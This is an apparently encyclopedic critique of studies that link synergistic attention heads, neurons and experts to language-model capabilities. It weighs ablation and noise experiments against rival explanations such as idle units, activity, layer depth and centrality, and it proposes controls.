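Disturbing redundant heads could have little effect for at least two reasons. Other heads may carry the same information, as the theory suggests, or the disturbed heads may do little in the first place. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation for some heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. These heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and contribute little to the predictions, especially in deeper layers. Removing them causes little loss.

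Such heads are redundant in the everyday sense of being unnecessary, which is different from sharing information with other heads. They could still receive a high redundancy score if their small outputs rise and fall together. Nobody has reported how many of them are in the redundant group that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disturbed. If there are many, the experiment is partly comparing heads that affect the model's output with heads that have little effect on it.

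### Groups of heads and single heads

Both experiments disturb many units at once, so their results apply to the core as a group and not necessarily to each unit in it. Suppose a task depends on only five of a model's 100 heads, and four of those five are in the top quarter by synergy. Adding noise to the top quarter would disturb four of the five, while adding it to a random quarter would disturb 1.25 on average (calculated for this reference). The core would look important even though 21 of its 25 heads contribute nothing to the task.

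Testing heads one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can miss heads that matter in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten GPT-2 heads on the sentences about Mary and John. It used mean replacement to measure how much different groups of these heads contributed to choosing the right name, then divided the contributions into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

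The strongest synergy was between induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, and heads that suppress the repeated name. Their average synergy was 0.383 and their redundancy 0.003. Three other heads had almost no effect when tested alone but contributed substantially in pairs. Removing a single high-synergy unit may therefore do little damage, even when synergy is defined by the effects of ablation.

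Two of the three heads, 9.9 and 10.0, are among GPT-2's main heads for copying the right name, so self-repair may explain why ablating either one alone has a weak effect. Synergy in this study is a property of ablation effects, so the same heads would not necessarily score highly under the method of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues.

A different ranking shows that a score can peak in the middle layers and predict damage without measuring synergy. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, recorded which token each head attended to most while models processed 500 school mathematics problems. The score of head $i$ is its entropy plus half the mutual information it has with every other head in its layer:

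$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} I(i;j)$$

This formula does not isolate synergy, yet the highest scores in TinyLlama were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. In GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in each layer raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. When 12% or less of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did less harm than removing the lowest-scoring heads.

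Bouchaffra also reports that every group of three heads was redundant. This is probably because there were too few samples. If a head's attention pattern is different for each of the 500 problems, the pattern identifies the problem and has an entropy of $\ln 500 = 6.215$. Any two such heads then appear to share all their information, whatever they do, so their mutual information is also 6.215. This is almost exactly the value reported for pairs in the first layer of BERT, another language model. Three such heads would look completely redundant for the same reason (calculated for this reference).

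In layers where this happens, the score mostly reflects how often a head's attention pattern repeats. A head that always attended to the first token would score low, so the ranking may succeed mainly by finding idle heads. The comparison shows that a ranking based on a much less specific property can beat a random order, though it does not test the synergy–redundancy rank directly.

### Higher-order computation and the brain

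Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret high synergy as a sign of higher-order computation. In their account, the middle layers combine information from different sources into new representations, and this makes those layers essential for generalisation, the ability to handle problems unlike those seen before. They use performance on MATH as a proxy for that ability.

MATH accuracy is a broad proxy for the ability to combine ideas in new ways. A model can also fail a problem because it misreads the question, forgets a formula or makes an arithmetic mistake. Accuracy after adding noise does not show which of these happened, so classifying the errors would help. If noise in the synergistic core mainly affected integration, the model should still recall individual formulas and carry out familiar operations but fail to combine them.

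The researchers also compare the large effect of damaging the synergistic core with findings that high-synergy brain regions are the most vulnerable when people lose consciousness through brain injury or drugs. They write that "the same is true in the human brain", but the brain findings concern which regions change most when someone loses consciousness, while the language-model experiments disturb selected units and measure the consequences. A region can change greatly during anaesthesia without being the one whose loss would cause unconsciousness. The comparison is about vulnerability and gives no evidence that language models are conscious.

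They propose several tests in people. The synergistic core should develop as children grow, and preliminary research on infants offers some support. It should also be especially vulnerable to diseases such as frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease. Their most specific prediction is that stimulating the brain's synergistic core should make it harder for someone to apply a learned rule in a new context, but not to perform the original task.

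This last prediction is that one ability should suffer and a related one should survive. The language-model experiments lack this comparison. Researchers could test a version of the prediction on a language model by giving it a rule with examples, then disturbing the core while the model applies the rule either to similar examples or to a new setting.

The paper acknowledges that its custom prompts are no substitute for large standard benchmarks. It also notes that the study mostly leaves out multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons that hold a large share of a transformer's weights and may store factual knowledge. The DeepSeek experiment is a partial exception because its experts are multilayer perceptrons. The results for the other three models cover only attention heads.

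### The claim of causal necessity

Riedl and Rosas describe the findings more strongly, citing the ablations as evidence that the synergistic core is "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration." They report no new ablations of language models, and Rosas co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

The experiments support a causal claim about the units, because changing them changed the models' behaviour. Calling the core "necessary" is a stronger claim, which implies that the capability cannot exist without the core. A fall in accuracy shows that a model relies on its core to some extent, but the model may still solve some problems without it or learn another method if trained further.

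Testing the second half of the claim, that the core matters for capabilities that demand integration, requires comparing tasks. The noise experiment measured accuracy only on MATH, so it cannot show whether the core specialises in integration or matters for everything. The table illustrates the two possibilities with invented losses, in percentage points.

| Explanation | MATH: noise in core | MATH: noise elsewhere | Simple task: noise in core | Simple task: noise elsewhere |
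|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core specialises in integration | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The core matters for everything | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The MATH results are the same under both explanations. Only the simple task tells them apart.

The simple task would also have to be about as difficult and as long as the mathematics. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps, none of which requires much integration, and noise lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The chance of getting all 20 right falls from 82% to 54%, while accuracy on a one-step task falls by two points (calculated for this reference). The number of steps alone could therefore explain a large loss on MATH and a small loss on simple questions.

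In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu et al. divide tasks for models that process images and text into synergy-driven tasks, which depend on combining the image with the text, and knowledge-driven tasks, which depend more on what the model learned in training. They study synergy between inputs, not between heads, but their division may offer suitable contrasts for ablation experiments. Researchers could use it to choose tasks that need different amounts of integration before disturbing any units.

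Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues could also make a rough comparison with their existing prompts. For each of the six categories, they could divide the divergence under the synergy order by the divergence under the random order. If the core specialises in integration, the ratio should be higher for the more demanding categories. The ratio would partly correct for stories having many more acceptable continuations than corrected sentences.

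Riedl and Rosas offer a closely related conjecture about other research, which found that models can lose middle layers with little harm. They suggest that this happens on tasks that need little integration, and that the layers become indispensable when a task needs more. Their example of such a task is deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, but the purpose of the trip requires taking the car.

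Their proposed test scores tasks by how much the correct answer depends on combining separate facts, then checks whether models do worse on high-scoring tasks than on low-scoring tasks that humans find equally hard. Controlling for difficulty addresses part of the problem with MATH. But the test does not disable any units, so a positive result would not show that the synergistic core handles the integration. Combining the test with the noise experiment would show whether it does.

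Riedl and Rosas also write that synergistic information "collapses sharply" under targeted disturbance while redundant codes degrade gracefully. The experiments measured predictions and accuracy but did not measure how much synergy or redundancy remained after the disturbance. Showing that one group collapses sharply and the other degrades gracefully would require performance curves for both at many levels of damage, and the removal experiment has no curve for the redundant group.

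The paper's guidelines for other researchers are more cautious than its summary of these results. According to the guidelines, correlational synergy does not justify a causal conclusion, and synergy in a system's behaviour does not establish a joint mechanism. They recommend ablation for causal claims and classify the language-model experiments as reaching that level of evidence. But ablation disables a unit rather than changing how synergistic it is, so ablation alone cannot show why the chosen units matter.

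The guidelines also recommend comparing synergy over time with values from shuffled data and repeating the analysis at a different timescale. The methods section of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describes no shuffled comparison and only one timescale, from each token to the next. A particularly useful shuffle would keep each head's own pattern over time but break its timing relative to other heads. If the same heads still ranked highest after this shuffle, their scores would mostly reflect how steady each head is by itself, and the ablations would be evidence that steady heads matter.

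## Activity and information content as a rival explanation

Activity, like steadiness, could raise a unit's synergy score without any interaction between units. A unit that never responds carries no information, while one that responds to many inputs and varies a lot can carry plenty, and the network may well need it whatever kind of information that is. If the synergy score mainly separates active units from inactive ones, removing the highest-scoring units first will do the most damage even if synergy plays no part in that damage.

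### Silent neurons

A silent neuron outputs zero for every input. Call it $X_1$ and pair it with any other neuron $X_2$. Because $X_1$ never varies, it provides no information about the target by itself and adds nothing to what $X_2$ provides. The pair's synergy under the MMI rule is therefore

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \max\{0,\, I(X_2;Y)\} = I(X_2;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = 0$$

The same holds for every partner, so a silent neuron has an average synergy of zero and is removed first when neurons are ablated from least to most synergistic. Setting its output to zero has no effect on the network because the output is already zero.

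Suppose four of the ten neurons in a layer are silent and the other six all have some synergy. Ablating the least synergistic neurons first then leaves performance unchanged for four steps, while the opposite order removes working neurons from the start. The two performance curves would separate even if the synergy score ranked the six working neurons no better than chance. Proca and colleagues do not report how many neurons in their logic-gate networks were silent. Some may well have been, since COPY needs so few neurons, but training can also leave spare neurons active.

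Silence is the extreme case of a general limit. A pair's MMI synergy is the smaller of the two losses from removing either unit, and removing a unit cannot lose more information than the unit's own entropy. So

$$S \le \min\{H(X_1),\, H(X_2)\}$$

and a unit's average synergy can never exceed its entropy. A neuron that is active for one input in a hundred has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so its score is at most 0.08, however intricately it works with its partners. The limit holds for any measure that never gives negative unique information.

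### Four units that do not interact

An example made for this reference shows how closely the score can follow entropy. Four independent units are each either on or off, and the next layer preserves all four states. Each unit then provides information equal to its entropy, and a pair provides the sum of its two entropies. Under the MMI rule, the pair's redundancy is the smaller of the two entropies. Its synergy is the sum minus the larger entropy, which also equals the smaller entropy.

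| Unit | Share of inputs for which it is on | Entropy | Average synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| B | 50% | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| C | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.31 bits |
| D | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Unit A, for instance, has 1 bit of synergy with B, 0.47 with C and none with D, an average of 0.49. Ranking the units by synergy gives the same order as ranking them by entropy, even though the next layer only copies them. Removing the two highest-scoring units leaves 0.47 of the original 2.47 bits, while removing the two lowest leaves 2 bits. An experimenter would see a wide gap between the two removal orders in a system with no interactions. Dividing each pair's synergy by its total information, as Proca and colleagues may have done, gives averages of 0.27, 0.27, 0.21 and 0 for A, B, C and D, so the order stays the same.

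Units A and B are the two independent bits from the background section, a case known as the two-bit copy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that $I_{\min}$ finds redundancy in this case, and the objection also applies to the MMI rule.

Some researchers reject the objection. The target's four states could just as well be called P, Q, R and S, and then nothing would mark one part of the target as belonging to one source. Independent sources can also rule out the same outcome. If both bits are 0, each separately excludes the state in which both are 1, and on one view that shared exclusion is redundancy. But if redundancy is defined this way, the resulting synergy is not evidence that two neurons work together.

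Thirteen of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare avoid the problem by giving independent sources no redundancy in the two-bit copy. One is the measure based on bets, which works only for two sources, but a pairwise score uses only two. Another is a modified MMI rule that gives uncorrelated sources zero redundancy. A third comes from *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) and limits redundancy in such cases to the mutual information between the sources. With any of the thirteen, all four units in the example score zero, because synergy minus redundancy is zero for every pair.

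Proca and colleagues' check with $I_{\min}$ is therefore inconclusive. In the example, the $I_{\min}$ scores are 0.41, 0.41, 0.16 and 0 (calculated for this reference), which are again in the same order.

Unlike the neurons in the example, the ten neurons in a real logic-gate network cannot all be independent, because four equally likely inputs carry only 2 bits in total. With three bins, a neuron's entropy can only be 0, 0.81, 1 or 1.5 bits (also calculated for this reference). The rival explanation is therefore strongest for neurons that always stay in the same bin, and weaker for differences among the rest.

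Entropy and synergy can also rank units differently. In the two hand-built exclusive-or networks described earlier, removing the unit with 1.5 bits of entropy caused a loss of 50 points, and removing any one of the three units with 0.81 bits caused a loss of 25. Entropy ranked all four units correctly, but synergy did not because it was zero for both units of network A. Four hand-built neurons are weak evidence about trained networks, but they show that an experiment could distinguish the two scores.

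### Tests of other single-unit scores

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that class selectivity, which once looked as promising as synergy does now, was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network that classified colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This was mostly due to the early layers.

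Later studies found that selectivity matters in some cases. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work in which removing units that respond strongly to lines at one angle hurt accuracy more than removing units without such a preference. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos discouraged class selectivity during training and found that networks do not need it and sometimes do better without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters in the first few passes through the training data. The link between a unit's score and its importance can thus depend on the feature, the layer and the stage of training.

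The closest test of the activity explanation comes from Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*. They trained five networks of two or four hidden layers on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For the first two collections they trained 50 copies of each network from different random starting weights, and for the third 35. They recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, and gave it three scores:

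- its entropy;
- its mutual information with the correct class;
- its Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which is high if the neuron responds to one class very differently from the way it responds on average.

None of these scores measures synergy. The researchers then removed neurons from each layer in ascending, descending and random order of score. The table shows accuracy relative to random removal, in percentage points, after they removed 80 of the 100 neurons in the first hidden layer.

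| Network | Score | Lowest first | Highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| FashionMNIST, trained with a penalty on large weights | Kullback–Leibler selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |

Proca and colleagues found the same pattern for synergy, but here it appeared with scores computed from one neuron at a time. The comparison with a random order also shows that both ends of the ranking contributed to the pattern. Entropy had a weaker effect than the other two scores on FashionMNIST, so a neuron's variability did not fully explain the pattern even there.

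Amjad and colleagues also found many idle neurons. In the third hidden layer of one CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of 250 neurons appeared to be active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that assigns zero to idle neurons, as pairwise synergy does, would appear to predict importance very well in that layer.

But activity did not always predict importance. In the second hidden layer of another CIFAR-10 network, more than half the neurons had zero entropy, yet removing them lowered accuracy. These neurons were always on, and the network used variations in the strength of their output, which the on–off record did not capture. Proca and colleagues' three bins might not capture such variations either. In networks whose neurons use the S-shaped sigmoid function, the links with importance were weak or inconsistent. In one such network,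 removing 80 low-entropy neurons from the first layer left accuracy 42.8 points lower than random removal did, possibly in part because zero is an unusual output for a sigmoid neuron.

The first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks is the most interesting case for synergy. Its neurons varied a lot but individually provided little information about the class. Removing them in order of that information, starting with either the most or the least informative, did more harm than removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the neurons may carry class information jointly. But in the networks trained with a penalty on large weights, entropy still predicted which neurons mattered, so activity was a useful guide to importance even if the layer was synergistic. The researchers did not compute synergy, so their results can't show whether it would have predicted importance better than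 entropy did.

An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), uses the exclusive-or to show how ranking neurons by mutual information can fail. When two neurons determine the class only in combination, this ranking puts both at the bottom, although the network needs them. Synergy would rank them highly, but so would entropy if each is on about half the time. The example therefore distinguishes synergy from mutual information but not from activity.

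### Output size in attention heads

In language models, "activity" can mean the size of a head's output, measured as the length of its output vector, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded. A larger output does not automatically raise the synergy score, because the score depends on the pattern in which the lengths rise and fall, and mutual information stays the same if every value in a series doubles. Size could still explain the results if heads with larger outputs also tend to have high synergy–redundancy ranks in trained models. The paper does not report that correlation, so this link is a conjecture.

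Output size has a more direct effect in the noise experiment. The researchers added noise to each chosen head's query and output weights, and the same noise in the output weights disturbs a more active head more. If heads in the synergistic core have larger outputs than redundant heads, the experiment disturbed them more, and some of the extra loss on MATH would come from that larger disturbance.

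### Heads that attend to the first token

The heads described earlier that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text have almost no effect. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* scored each head by the average attention it gives the marker, then zeroed the output weights of the highest-scoring heads. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The last column is for a method that removes components whose weights are small after adjusting for the activity of their inputs.

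| Model | Share removed | Intact | First-token heads removed | Removal by weights and activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.572 |

Removing an eighth of the heads lowered the two smaller models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Llama's accuracy fell further when 25% of its heads were removed, from 0.653 to 0.524 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The last column shows that a measure that includes activity was worse than the direction of a head's attention at identifying which heads could be removed with little loss. This is evidence against the simplest form of the rival explanation.

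These results matter for synergy because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the synergy order with random orders, which include idle heads. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 heads are idle and none of them is in the top quarter by synergy. Removing the top quarter then disables 25 working heads, while removing a random quarter disables 17.5 on average. The synergy order would do more damage only because it avoids idle heads.

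We don't know whether the ranking avoids first-token heads. Such a head makes a nearly constant contribution, but its score depends on the pattern of its small fluctuations, not their size. If the fluctuations are unpredictable, the head gets low synergy and low redundancy, which puts it near the middle of the ranking. As explained earlier, fluctuations shared with other heads would put it near the bottom, and slow, independent drift could put it near the top. Heads of this last kind cannot be typical of the top-ranked heads, because removing the top-ranked heads changed the predictions so much.

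The positions of these heads only partly fit the conjecture. They are concentrated in deeper layers, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found mostly redundancy. The early layers are also mostly redundant, but in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B they contain few first-token heads. Removing single heads from these early layers also hardly affected MMLU accuracy, so they may contain dispensable heads of another kind.

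### Experts that the model rarely selects

An expert's activity can be defined precisely as how often the router selects it. If the router never selects an expert during a test, removing that expert causes zero behaviour divergence. An expert selected for 1% of tokens can directly affect only those tokens, although its output may indirectly affect later ones.

Selection frequency could also affect the synergy score. If the recorded output length is zero whenever the router does not select an expert, an expert that goes unused throughout a response has a constant series, which contains no synergy. The on–off record of an expert that runs for one token in ten has 0.47 bits of entropy, like unit C above, compared with 1 bit for an expert that runs half the time. Frequent selection alone does not produce a high score, because the record must also be predictable from one token to the next.

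In mixture-of-experts models, ablating an expert can do more damage if the model selects that expert often. High-synergy experts may be selected more often, but this is a conjecture, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how often DeepSeek V2 Lite selected the experts that they ranked highest. Since random orders include rarely used experts, selection frequency alone could explain why ablating experts in order of synergy did more damage in that model than ablating them in random order.

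### Controls that would decide

The easiest control is to exclude every unit whose output never changes, rank the rest again and repeat the ablation. If the gap between the two orders disappears, idle units caused it, but if the gap remains, the score is also informative about units whose output varies.

Researchers could go further by matching each high-synergy neuron with a low-synergy neuron in the same layer that has about the same average activity and entropy, then removing each one separately and comparing the damage. Entropy takes only a few values in the logic-gate networks, so close matches should be easy to find. In language models, they would match heads on the average length of their output vectors, how much that length varies, and how well its earlier values predict later ones. They would match experts on how often the router selects them. The recordings that produced the synergy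 scores contain all of this information except the selection counts.

Partial correlation uses all the units instead of selected pairs. Let $r_{SD}$ be the correlation between synergy and damage, $r_{SH}$ between synergy and entropy, and $r_{HD}$ between entropy and damage. The correlation between synergy and damage that remains after accounting for entropy is

$$r_{SD\cdot H} = \frac{r_{SD} - r_{SH}\,r_{HD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SH}^2)(1-r_{HD}^2)}}$$

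Suppose, with invented values, that synergy correlates with damage at 0.6 and entropy correlates with damage at 0.7. If synergy and entropy correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation between synergy and damage, controlling for entropy, is only 0.09. If synergy and entropy correlate at 0.3, it is 0.57. The same correlation of 0.6 could thus be almost entirely due to entropy or almost independent of it. Ranks would be safer than raw values, because partial correlation assumes linear relationships.

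Another test is to ablate units cumulatively in order of each unit's own mutual information with the target used in the synergy score. A second run could order them by entropy. If performance falls as fast in either run as it does when units are removed in order of synergy, the experiment gives no reason to single out synergy. The most useful units for this test would be those ranked differently by these measures and by synergy, such as neurons that carry little information about the next layer individually but a lot in pairs.

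Researchers could also recompute the scores with a measure that avoids the two-bit copy problem. This would remove the synergy attributed to independent units merely because they are active, and it would require new ablations only if the order of the units changed.

A unit has to vary to have any synergy, so matching units on entropy also removes part of what makes synergy possible. If synergy predicted nothing more after matching, the synergy score would be no better than a simple measure of activity for finding important units, but the network could still depend on the information that its active units carry together.

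## Depth and centrality as a rival explanation

Two equally active heads can differ in importance because of where they sit in the network. The synergy order, unlike a random one, removes mostly middle-layer heads at first. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed the same number of parameters in each condition, but they report no comparison that also matches the layers. If middle-layer heads matter more for any reason, the synergy order will do more damage than a random one.

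A node's position in a network can make a large difference to how much damage its removal does. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes removing random nodes from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, one layer at a time. The damage varied greatly between layers.

Depth cannot explain the results from the logic-gate networks. Proca and colleagues ranked each neuron only against others in its own layer, so they removed neurons equally from every layer in both removal orders.

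### Eight heads in four layers

A hypothetical model has four layers with two heads each. Removing a head lowers performance by an amount that depends only on its layer, and removing several heads lowers it by the sum of their individual losses. The heads are ranked by synergy, with 8 the highest.

| Layer | Synergy ranks of its two heads | Loss from removing either head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 points |
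| 2 | 7 and 6 | 8 points |
| 3 | 8 and 5 | 8 points |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 2 points |

Removing the two heads ranked highest for synergy lowers performance by 16 points, while removing two random heads lowers it by 10 on average. After four removals, the losses are 32 and 20 points. Removing heads in synergy order causes a larger total loss than removing them at random until every head is gone, even though a head's synergy has no effect on the damage from removing it.

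The problem appears when we compare heads within a layer, where the higher-ranked head matters exactly as much as the lower-ranked one. Huang used a similar control for a different score, and Amjad and colleagues also removed neurons layer by layer.

Another control is to shuffle the ranks within each layer. The shuffled order takes heads from the same layers at the same steps as the synergy order, but chooses at random between the heads in a layer. If synergy mattered beyond depth, the synergy order would do more damage than the shuffled one. In the example, the first two removals reduce performance by 16 points under both orders. The comparison is only informative early on, because after four removals both orders have removed the same four heads, which are all the heads in layers 2 and 3.

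Concentrated removal could also do more harm when all layers are equally important. Suppose a model has ten layers of ten heads, and a layer fails once it loses more than half its heads. Removing all 30 heads in three layers makes those three layers fail, whereas removing 30 heads at random makes 0.4 layers fail on average (calculated for this reference). The shuffled order controls for this too, because it is just as concentrated.

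### Models without their middle layers

The simplest depth explanation requires middle layers to matter more than others. Research on pruning, which makes models smaller by deleting parts of them, often finds that middle layers matter less.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) deleted the layers that changed their input least. Removing 10 of Llama 2-13B's 40 layers lowered its score only from 55.0 to 52.2 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When they removed single layers from two smaller models, the least important were mostly in the middle and later parts. The first layers and the last layer were often more important.

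Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2-7B. Skipping an early layer was catastrophic for predicting words, while skipping a middle layer did much less harm. Skipping several middle layers lowered benchmark scores gradually. But the middle layers were not interchangeable, since replacing them with copies of the central layer did more damage than leaving them out.

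If heads followed the same pattern, ablating them in random order should do more damage than ablating them in synergy order, because the random order includes more heads from the early layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the synergy order did more damage. Adding noise to the redundant heads, many of which are in early layers, also did the least harm on MATH.

A third study, *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025), is weaker evidence that middle layers are dispensable. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite it as showing that models can learn to skip their middle layers entirely. Lawson and Aitchison trained 12-layer models with gates that could bypass middle layers for some tokens. Without a training penalty to encourage skipping, the models hardly skipped any layers. With the penalty, they predicted text no better than ordinary models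 with fewer layers that used the same amount of computation.

One reason the pruning results don't rule out depth is that most of these studies remove whole layers, while most of the synergy experiments disturbed only attention heads. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the attention layers from Llama-3-70B. The model ran 43.4% faster and lost only 1.8% of its performance, but removing the blocks of neurons between attention layers was catastrophic.

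Men and colleagues report that deleting the whole last layer of Llama 2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, while deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. The layer is therefore vital even though its heads are almost dispensable. If the same is true of early layers, the most important heads could be in the middle layers, although those layers are not the most important overall.

The other reason is the choice of measure. Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama 2-7B. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.17 to 43.35, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. That is an extra 2.3 bits of surprise per token (calculated for this reference). Behaviour divergence also measures changes in token predictions, so removing layers that barely affect a multiple-choice score could still produce a large divergence.

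### Whether the pruning studies used easy tasks

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply instead that middle layers looked redundant because the pruning studies tested tasks that need little integration. This resembles the conjecture by Riedl and Rosas.

Later pruning research partly supports them. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers written by the intact model. The resulting model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing out a solution or a summary. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the intact model scored 79.3% and a pruned one 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on such problems raised the score only to 51.5%. Sun and colleagues also found that skipping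 layers hurt mathematics and abstract reasoning most.

But written solutions are also longer than multiple-choice answers, and Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as the model writes. When they removed 27% of Llama 2-7B, its summarization score fell from 19.40 to 0.67, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points.

Accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that errors from pruning did not build up enough to hurt answers to knowledge questions, even when the model generated many tokens. Shrestha and colleagues also tested 200 sums such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model had no long solution to write. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially.

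This last result fits the reply only if combining three small numbers counts as integration. Researchers need to classify tasks as "integrative" or "simple" before removing anything, because afterward they could easily choose the label according to whether performance on the task dropped.

The location of the damage doesn't always match the reply either. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing deeper layers led to frequent arithmetic errors. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test when early layers were removed, and that removing middle layers also lowered its score. Mathematics therefore seems to depend on much of the network.

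A direct test would keep the prompt and the length of the answer the same. Given the sum above, a model could report either the first number, 7, or the result, 6, and only the result requires it to combine numbers. If the reply is right, removing middle layers should impair reporting the result much more than reporting the first number, and removing outer layers should not produce this difference. Because copying is easier than arithmetic, the test should also include a harder retrieval task, such as finding one number in a long list, on which the intact model is no more accurate than on the sums.

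Even if the reply is correct, it makes the depth explanation more plausible for the noise experiment. If mathematics depends heavily on the middle layers, adding noise to almost any group of heads there could lower MATH scores. To show that synergy matters as well, researchers would have to compare heads from the same layers.

### Synergistic and redundant heads in neighbouring layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) partially controlled for depth in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They scored heads by synergy minus redundancy, then removed them while testing five models on GSM8K. They left the first and last layers intact, so damage to those layers could not affect the comparison.

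They also removed the most redundant heads first, an order that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out. Accuracy fell more slowly than when they removed the most synergistic heads first, and the results of random removal were typically in between. This makes it less likely that the heads at both ends of the ranking are especially important.

The result for Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful for separating synergy from depth. There, layers with mostly synergistic heads alternate with layers of mostly redundant ones, instead of forming one broad band in the middle. The two groups therefore differ less in depth, but removing synergistic heads first still did more damage. This is evidence against explaining the damage by a simple contrast between middle and outer layers. Differences between neighbouring layers could still explain it, and the study did not compare high- and low-scoring heads within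 a layer.

Other results in the same paper favour the depth explanation. Zhang and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the model's running representation. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. Later layers therefore seem to depend on the middle layers, regardless of which heads in them are most synergistic.

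The location of the synergy peak also depends on what researchers record. When Zhang and colleagues recorded blocks of neurons instead of attention heads, synergy rose more gradually with depth and peaked at different depths in different models. Researchers could use this variation to test whether the most damaging layers to remove shift from model to model along with the synergy peak. If they do, a general advantage of middle layers would not explain the shift.

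### Why the synergy score is already a measure of centrality

A node's centrality is its importance in a network's pattern of connections. *Dynamical signatures of structural connectivity damage to a model of the brain* (2016) uses several measures of centrality to choose targets for simulated lesions. The simplest is degree, the number of links a node has. Node strength is the sum of those links' weights. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through the node.

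Pairwise synergy values form a network of this kind, with units as nodes and the synergy $S_{ij}$ between units $i$ and $j$ as the weight of their link. With $N$ units, the strength of unit $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij}$$

and its average synergy is

$$\bar{S}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{N-1}$$

A unit's average synergy is its node strength divided by the number of other units in the layer, so both measures rank units in the same order. In a layer of ten neurons, for example, an average synergy of 0.2 bits means a strength of 1.8 bits. The synergy–redundancy rank is a unit's strength rank in the synergy graph minus its strength rank in the redundancy graph.

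This kind of centrality correlates perfectly with synergy scores, so no experiment can control for it while letting the scores vary. The partial correlation described in the previous section would require dividing by zero. Betweenness in the synergy graph is a separate quantity, and researchers could test whether it predicts damage better than synergy scores do.

### Efficient and modular graphs

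The contrast between an efficient synergy graph and a modular redundancy graph, described earlier, rests on two measures. Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of 1 divided by the length of the path between them:

$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between two nodes, and stronger links count as shorter. Modularity compares the weight of the links inside each group of nodes with the weight expected by chance:

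$$Q = \sum_g \left[\frac{W_g}{m} - \left(\frac{K_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of the links inside group $g$, $K_g$ is the summed strength of the group's nodes, and $m$ is the total weight of all links. The squared term is the share of total link weight expected inside the group if links were placed without regard to the groups.

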